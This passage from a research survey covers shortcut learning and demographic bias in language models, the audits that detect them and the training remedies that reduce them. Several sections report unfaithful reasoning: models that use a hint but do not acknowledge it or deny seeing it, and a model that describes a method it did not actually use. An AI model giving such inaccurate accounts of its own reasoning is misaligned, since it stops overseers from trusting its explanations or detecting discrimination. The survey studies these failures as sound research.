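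Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned one race-related feature in 67.5% of its responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1, sometimes to say that race was irrelevant. Such a statement alerts readers to check whether race had an effect, but does not prove that it had none.

Estimates of how often reasoning models acknowledge a hint that influenced their answer vary widely. Young cites a 2025 study in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Young tested 12 open reasoning models on 498 exam questions and found rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. The models acknowledged hints much more often in their reasoning than in their final answers, so someone who sees only the answer may miss the acknowledgment. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes earlier cases in which reasoning models denied seeing a hint that they had used.

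These figures depend on what counts as an acknowledgment. Young notes that three ways of classifying the same responses gave rates up to 12.9 points apart. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. Such an explanation might describe real steps but be incomplete. But an explanation that omits the influence of race is inadequate for detecting discrimination, even if the steps it describes are real.

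The problem also occurs without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* reports that models sometimes answer "yes" to both "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?", and give a plausible argument each time.

### Asking models for the causes

Xie, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *BiasCause*, asked models directly for the causes behind their answers. They wrote 1,788 questions about eight traits, including gender, race and age, and had four models draw a causal graph for each answer. They classify the graphs as follows:

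- Mistaken: at least one arrow is false.
- Biased: a path leads from a trait such as gender to an outcome for which fairness matters, such as intelligence or caregiving.
- Contextually grounded: the path leads to an outcome for which the trait is relevant, such as who worked in early textile mills.

A graph can be both mistaken and biased, as in "name → gender → interest in science". There are questions designed to elicit biased graphs, grounded graphs, and graphs that are both mistaken and biased. The last kind asks for a job, a field of study or a personality trait based only on a name. The table gives the share of correct answers:

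| Model | Biased questions | Grounded questions | Name questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 27B | 10.2% | 92.1% | 14.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.6% | 93.2% | 0.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 13.8% | 92.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.1% | 94.0% | 0.0% |

The low scores exaggerate how biased the models are. On a question about who is more likely to be the main caregiver for elderly parents, "women" counts as wrong, although women do provide more of this care in many countries. The questions came from a model instructed to find ones that other models would answer with bias. Claude's score on the biased questions also rose from 3.1% to 30.0% when the prompt did not request a graph. In the graphs, the arrow from name to gender counts as a mistake because names do not cause gender, but the arrow may only show that the model inferred the gender from the name.

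The graphs are more useful as a contrast to the hiring explanations. Between 46% and 62% of the wrong answers to name questions came with a graph that was both mistaken and biased, so the models often wrote in their graphs that they had inferred a group from the name and used it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was one of these models, yet it never mentioned race or gender when it explained its hiring decisions to Karvonen and Marks. The factors a model reports therefore depend heavily on how it is asked to explain its answer.

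Xie and colleagues do not assume that the graphs match the models' internal processes. They checked whether Gemma's answers changed when it had to draw the graph first, and 65 of 72 stayed the same. They take this as evidence that the graphs are more than after-the-fact justifications. But the answers would also stay the same if the graph had no influence on them.

### From the cue to its route

An audit can show that changing a name changes a decision, but not why. Keita and colleagues note that a name can suggest education, income and citizenship as well as race. First names also suggest age, because they go in and out of fashion. If a model's decisions differ between two lists of names, it may therefore be responding partly to class or age.

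Intervening inside a model can narrow the possibilities, as the midpoint edit did for colleges. *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare* (2025) found that changing the gender information inside three open models influenced their clinical predictions, such as a patient's risk of depression.

But an intervention may also activate a dormant pathway. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, a preliminary draft, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) tested 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications and found that names had no effect on approvals. When they took the average difference between Gemma 3 12B's activations for Black and White applicants and added it to one of its middle layers, nearly all of the decisions they tested in one direction reversed. They multiplied this difference by as much as 40, which may put the model in a state that no real application produces. The result shows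 that someone could manipulate the model through race, but it doesn't show that race affects the model's ordinary decisions.

None of these audits examined a system that an employer, bank or hospital was using. Gao and colleagues report that in June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that the software company Workday must face claims that its screening tools discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers. The ruling does not establish that the claims are true. The alleged race and gender bias is in the opposite direction from what most recent audits of language models have found. Those audits cannot show whether the claims are true, because a company's screening software may use a different model, different prompts or no language model at all.

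## Whether remedies hold when the cue changes

If a remedy that stops a model from following a cue improves its performance on new data, the cue was causing errors. In CausaLM, making a classifier forget a planted gender cue raised its accuracy on balanced data from 92% to 97%. Such evidence is stronger when the new data differ from the examples used to design the remedy, because a model can also learn to pass one particular test.

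### Worst-group accuracy

Average accuracy is a poor way to judge a remedy, because the cue is right in most examples. Suppose that a cue agrees with the label in 900 of 1,000 test examples. A model gets all of these right, but only half of the 100 in which the cue misleads:

| Group | Examples | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes", cue present | 450 | 100% |
| "No", cue absent | 450 | 100% |
| "Yes", cue absent | 50 | 50% |
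| "No", cue present | 50 | 50% |
| All | 1,000 | 95% |

Worst-group accuracy is a model's accuracy on the group where it does worst. Here it is 50%, no better than guessing, although average accuracy is 95%.

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, applied this measure to MNLI, dividing the sentence pairs into six groups by label and by whether a negation word such as "never" was present. Pairs with a negation word are usually labeled contradictions, and only 1,521 of the 206,175 training pairs have both a negation word and a second sentence that follows from the first. BERT labeled 82.5% of the test pairs correctly overall, but only 65.7% in the group where it did worst.

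Calculating worst-group accuracy requires labeling every test example for the cue, so a model with a high score may still follow a cue that nobody has labeled.

### Balancing the data

The most direct remedy is to change the training data so that the cue no longer predicts the label. Developers can add examples in which the cue misleads, or discard examples in which it helps. On MNLI, training on a subset with equal numbers of examples from each group gave a worst-group accuracy of 68.9%, compared with 65.9% for standard training, according to results collected in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022). The gain is probably small partly because the balanced subset has only about 9,100 training pairs, with 1,521 from each of six groups.

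Balancing cannot remove every shortcut, according to Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*. They give an example with four training texts:

| Text | Sentiment |
|---|---|
| very good | positive |
| very bad | negative |
| not good | negative |
| not bad | positive |

As in Eisenstein's example with "delicious" and "wasn't", no single word predicts the label. But a model could memorize that "very good" is positive and then misjudge "not very good". Preventing this would require balancing pairs of words too, making "not good" positive as often as negative, and the data would then contain nothing to learn. In general, if the longest text has n words, balancing every combination of up to n words removes all information about the labels. Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether an intermediate amount of balancing could remove every spurious correlation and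 still leave enough to learn from.

They also argue that complete balance is undesirable because readers need default assumptions. People assume that someone who receives a gift is happy unless the text suggests otherwise, and a model would not learn this from a perfectly balanced dataset.

They accept that balancing removes some shortcuts. Their argument applies less to irrelevant cues, such as a name in a job application, because a model loses no useful information when names stop predicting the label.

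Joshi and colleagues found a similar difference between relevant and irrelevant features. They trained RoBERTa-large only on sentence pairs with high word overlap, with the labels balanced, and the model did poorly on pairs with low overlap. When the groups differed only in whether the text ended in "!!", training on one group carried over to the other. The two overlap groups may require different knowledge. Recognizing that "the whole week" means "the entire week" requires knowledge of vocabulary, while inferring that someone in northern Canada lives in a cold place requires knowledge of geography.

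In *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers* (2026), models judge whether a statement is provable. Balancing weakened the correlations between individual features and the answer, but the paper notes that models may still exploit more complex combinations of features.

### Remedies that require knowing the cue

Developers who know the cue can train a deliberately bad model that uses nothing else, then train the main model to supply what the bad one lacks. Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, multiply the two models' probabilities during training:

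combined probability of a label ∝ p(label) × b(label)

Here p comes from the main model and b from the shortcut model, and ∝ means the results are rescaled to add up to 1. Suppose the main model is undecided between "yes" and "no", at 0.5 each, and the shortcut model gives "yes" 0.9 because the sentences share all their words. The combined probability of "yes" is then 0.9. If "yes" is correct, the error is only 0.1, so the main model learns little from the example. If "no" is correct, the error is 0.9 and the training signal is nine times as strong. After training, the team discards the shortcut model and uses only the main model.

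With BERT, this raised accuracy on HANS from 62.4% to 67.9% and lowered it on MNLI from 84.2% to 83.0%. A simpler method, which gives less weight to examples that the shortcut model gets right, did better on both, scoring 69.2% on HANS and 83.5% on MNLI. The ranking of the two methods is uncertain because HANS scores varied a lot between runs, as they did across the 100 copies of BERT.

The simpler method, which reweights examples, can fail when the cue only rules out one answer. Clark and colleagues added a token to MNLI sentence pairs. The token matched the correct label 3% of the time, so it nearly always ruled out one of the three labels. The shortcut model then gave the correct label a probability of about 50% in almost every example, so the examples received similar weights. When the team randomized the token in the test data, reweighting scored 70.4%, compared with 77.3% for multiplying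 the probabilities and 68.1% for no remedy.

The shortcut model for HANS used features such as whether every word of the second sentence appears in the first, which is one of the heuristics HANS tests. The improvement therefore shows what developers can do once they have identified the cue.

Sagawa and colleagues instead change what training minimizes. Standard training lowers the average loss over all examples, while group-robust training lowers the loss of whichever group is currently worst:

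minimize over the model's settings: max over groups g of (average loss in g)

Group-robust training barely helped at first. BERT could fit almost every training example, including those in the rare groups, so no group had a large loss left to reduce. Its worst-group accuracy on test data was 66.4%, compared with 65.7% for standard training. When the team stopped training early, before BERT had memorized the rare examples, group-robust training raised worst-group accuracy from 66.0% to 77.7% and lowered average accuracy from 82.8% to 81.4%.

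Kirichenko and colleagues change even less. They train a model normally, discard only its last layer, and train a new one on a small set with equal groups. They tested this on MNLI and on CivilComments, a collection of online comments labeled as toxic or not. The CivilComments groups depend on whether a comment mentions any of eight identities, such as female, Black or Muslim. The table gives worst-group accuracy followed by average accuracy:

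| Training | Group labels needed | MNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | None | 65.9% / 82.8% | 55.6% / 92.1% |
| Group-robust | Training and validation data | 77.7% / 81.4% | 69.9% / 88.9% |
| New last layer | Validation data only | 74.7% / 82.1% | 70.1% / 87.2% |

Validation data are examples that developers set aside to choose a model's settings. Someone who looked only at average accuracy would choose standard training in both tasks.

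The gains from retraining the last layer suggest that the original models already encoded much of what they needed but gave the cue too much weight in that layer. This remedy cannot help if the earlier layers never learned the intended feature. In one image test where an easy digit always predicted the label, researchers could not accurately recover the intended feature, a picture of a car or truck, from the network's representations.

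Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) tested last-layer re-training on medical data in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* They conclude that it can improve worst-group accuracy but that models remain susceptible to spurious correlations.

### Remedies that do not require naming the cue

People can also edit examples without knowing which cues a model follows. In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) asked crowd workers to edit movie reviews so that the opposite label applied, without making unnecessary changes. A negative review of a horror film might become a positive review of the same film, so that "horror" appears with both labels and no longer predicts either.

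Workers did the same for SNLI, changing either the first sentence (the premise) or the second (the hypothesis) of each pair. The table compares versions of BERT fine-tuned on different data:

| Training data | Original pairs | Edited premises | Edited hypotheses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,300 original pairs | 77.8% | 44.6% | 66.1% |
| 8,300 original and edited pairs | 73.5% | 64.6% | 69.6% |
| 500,000 original pairs | 90.4% | 54.3% | 74.3% |

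Including edited pairs in BERT's training data, without increasing the amount of data, raised its accuracy on edited premises by 20 points. This version of BERT also did better on edited premises than one trained on 60 times as much unedited data, though not on edited hypotheses. But the training and test edits came from the same project, so BERT may have partly learned how these workers edit.

Tests on other kinds of text are more convincing because nobody had edited examples from those sources, though the gains are smaller. BERT trained on 3,400 original and edited movie reviews scored 85.1% on Amazon reviews, 82.9% on tweets and 89.4% on Yelp reviews, compared with 80.0%, 79.3% and 85.3% when trained on 3,400 original reviews. The main drawback of editing is the labor, since workers took about five minutes per review.

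A person can also look for unwanted features inside the model. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, first train a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a representation x as a sum of features:

x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b + error

Each v is a direction in the representation, each f is the strength of one feature, and b is a constant vector. For any text, most of the strengths are zero, which makes it easier to tell what each feature responds to. The team then estimates which features affect a classifier's output, inspects them, and sets those irrelevant to the task to zero.

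They tested the method on a classifier that was meant to distinguish professors from nurses by their biographies. Every professor in the training data was male and every nurse was female, so gender predicted the label perfectly. The team found 67 influential features in Pythia-70M and judged 55 of them irrelevant, including some that promoted words associated with women. These are the results on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses:

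| Classifier | Matches profession | Matches gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Features removed | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| Features removed, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The original classifier evidently relied on gender, and removing the features almost eliminated that reliance. Unlike remedies that depend on balanced groups, the method needs no examples of female professors or male nurses. In principle, it can also work when the cue is not known beforehand. But the researchers had planted this cue, so the test does not show how reliably people would spot an unexpected one. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) describes a later method that reached similar accuracy on this kind of task with fewer features and much less computing time.

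The midpoint edit that Karvonen and Marks applied to hiring models is less general, because someone must name race or gender first.

### Interchange intervention training

Most remedies discourage an unwanted rule without specifying what should replace it. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, instead train a network to follow a chosen causal structure. They write a small program that solves the task and match one of its intermediate steps to a group of numbers inside the network. Training then proceeds as follows:

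1. Run the network on two inputs, called the base and the source.
2. Copy the chosen internal numbers from the source run into the base run.
3. Make the same swap in the program.
4. Adjust the network so that its output moves closer to the program's.

Interchange accuracy is the share of such swaps for which the network and the program give the same output.

Their toy network receives two inputs, a and b, each 1 for true or 0 for false, and must answer "true" only if both are true. It computes two internal numbers:

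h₁ = 0.45a + 0.05b

h₂ = 0.05a + 0.50b

The network outputs "true" if h₁ + h₂ − 1 is above zero. This value is 0.05 when both inputs are true and negative for the other three input combinations, so the network is always right.

In the program, h₁ should represent only a, and h₂ only b. When the source is (true, false) and the base is (false, true), copying h₁ from the source gives h₁ = 0.45 and h₂ = 0.50. The program now has two true values and answers "true", but the network's total is −0.05, so it answers "false". The network had relied on the small amount of b in h₁ and of a in h₂. With 16 ordered pairs of inputs and two numbers to swap, there are 32 swaps. The network and program agree on 26 of them, an interchange accuracy of 81.25%. After a single training update, the weights 0.45 and 0.50 had grown to about 0.50 and 0.55, among other small changes, and interchange accuracy was 100%.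 The network's ordinary answers stayed the same, so testing them could not have revealed the difference.

For NLI, the team used MQNLI, a set of artificial sentence pairs. For example, "every baker happily eats some stale bread" contradicts "some angry baker does not eat some bread". Their program works out the relation between the phrases "happily eats some stale bread" and "eat some bread", then uses it to label the pair. They trained BERT to represent that relation at the verb of the first sentence. Earlier fine-tuning had reached about 90% accuracy. When the relation was placed in layer 6 or later, both ordinary and interchange accuracy came close to 100%.

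Training on extra pairs, made by exchanging phrases between sentences, also brought ordinary accuracy to nearly 100%, but interchange accuracy stayed very low. BERT can therefore answer correctly without representing the relation at the location the program requires. It might still represent the relation elsewhere, because the test covers only that location.

An image task gives clearer evidence about distribution shift. One handwritten digit indicates which of three others to read, and certain digits never appear in certain positions in the training data. A standard network scored 99.1% in training but 0% on the missing combinations. Interchange training raised the score on those combinations to 93.9%, but only when it also swapped values between positions, which teaches the network to treat a digit the same way wherever it appears. Without those swaps, the score was 0.1%.

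The main limitation is that someone must write the program, which is possible for artificial sentences, but nobody has a complete program for understanding ordinary text. *Causal Distillation for Language Models* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2021) uses a larger BERT in place of the program, but a smaller model trained to imitate it could also copy its shortcuts.

### Scale, instruction training and reasoning

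Larger models have often done better on tests of shortcuts, including WinoBias and HANS with a few examples. But those models may also differ in their training, so a fairer comparison varies the size and keeps the data that contains the cues the same. All three sizes of Tülu 3 share the same fine-tuning examples and learned the accidental cues in them. Murray and colleagues found no clear trend with size, though the smallest model learned the cues most consistently.

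*Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* compares models trained on preferences between answers when a cue held in either 10% or 90% of the training data. On one instruction-following task, the accuracy of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 was 42.4% in the 10% condition and 38.2% in the 90% condition. The accuracy of the 8-billion-parameter version was 40.4% and 37.2%, respectively. The larger model was more accurate in both conditions, but its accuracy fell slightly more.

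*The Devil Is in the Details* (2025) reports a similar pattern in reward models that judge answers about images. Models with 2, 4 and 8 billion parameters all did poorly under the hardest distribution shifts. Giving training examples different weights improved their average accuracy on shifted data by 6.4, 6.8 and 10.4 points respectively.

Instruction training does not reliably remove shortcuts. In experiments by Shaib and colleagues, OLMo-2 models relied on sentence templates to a similar degree with and without instruction training. Tülu 3's accidental cues came from its instruction data.

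The cleanest test of reasoning switches it on and off in the same model. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) did this with three Claude 4.5 models and Qwen3 32B, which had to weigh sources of information. The models favored sources presented in the style of a careful study, whether or not the numbers in them made sense. The table gives the effect of a plausible presentation, on the paper's own scale, when no other source agreed:

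| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.48 | 0.53 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.11 | 0.24 |

It is reasonable for a model to respond somewhat to presentation, since a described method can be evidence of quality. Ignoring implausible numbers is harder to defend, and all four models still did this with reasoning.

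Models can also take shortcuts when they reason in steps. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) trained models on problems of the form (a − b) × c, using arithmetic in which numbers wrap around at 38. If c is 0, the answer is always 0, and if c is 19, the answer is 0 whenever a − b is even. The models were more likely to bypass the intermediate step when the value of c made 0 a good guess. This is valid when c is 0 but can give a wrong answer when c is 19.

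A model's written steps may not reveal the shortcut it used. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes an earlier study of how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. The model partly used memorized patterns for sums of numbers near 36 and 60, but when asked for its method, it gave the steps for adding digit by digit and carrying.

Models trained to reason also remain sensitive to irrelevant information in math problems. *SWEET* (2026) locates the parts of a model that respond to such information and weakens them by editing the model's weights, without further training. Across five open reasoning models and five benchmarks, the edits raised average accuracy on the original and altered problems and narrowed the gap between them. But they lowered accuracy for some combinations of model and benchmark, and the paper tested only math.

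### Cures that do not transfer, and cures that remove too much

A remedy may work only on the test it was designed for. BERT scored 99% on HANS pairs after training on similar ones, but Tucker and colleagues could not detect that it used syntax to do so. Joshi and colleagues' tests of RoBERTa suggested that some errors on HANS come from unfamiliar constructions, which a remedy for word-matching alone may not fix.

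*Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested transfer more directly, in models that answer questions about images. It identified 124 misleading patterns and found that even leading models often relied on them. Fine-tuning on artificial examples of some patterns improved performance on patterns absent from the training data. But overall performance fell, possibly because the same cues help with ordinary questions.

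Completely removing a cue does the most harm when the task requires it. Joshi and colleagues used INLP to erase word overlap from the representations of a RoBERTa model trained on balanced data. After about 300 rounds, a probe could no longer detect overlap well, and accuracy fell sharply on high-overlap pairs in which the second sentence does not follow from the first. These are the pairs on which a remedy for word-matching should improve accuracy. Erasing the "!!" cue, which the task never requires, had little effect on accuracy.

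A good model still has to detect shared words, so a probe for word overlap is a poor test of whether a remedy for word-matching has worked. One team applied three methods that weaken the link between overlap and the label, and by one measure overlap became slightly easier to read from the model's representations after each.
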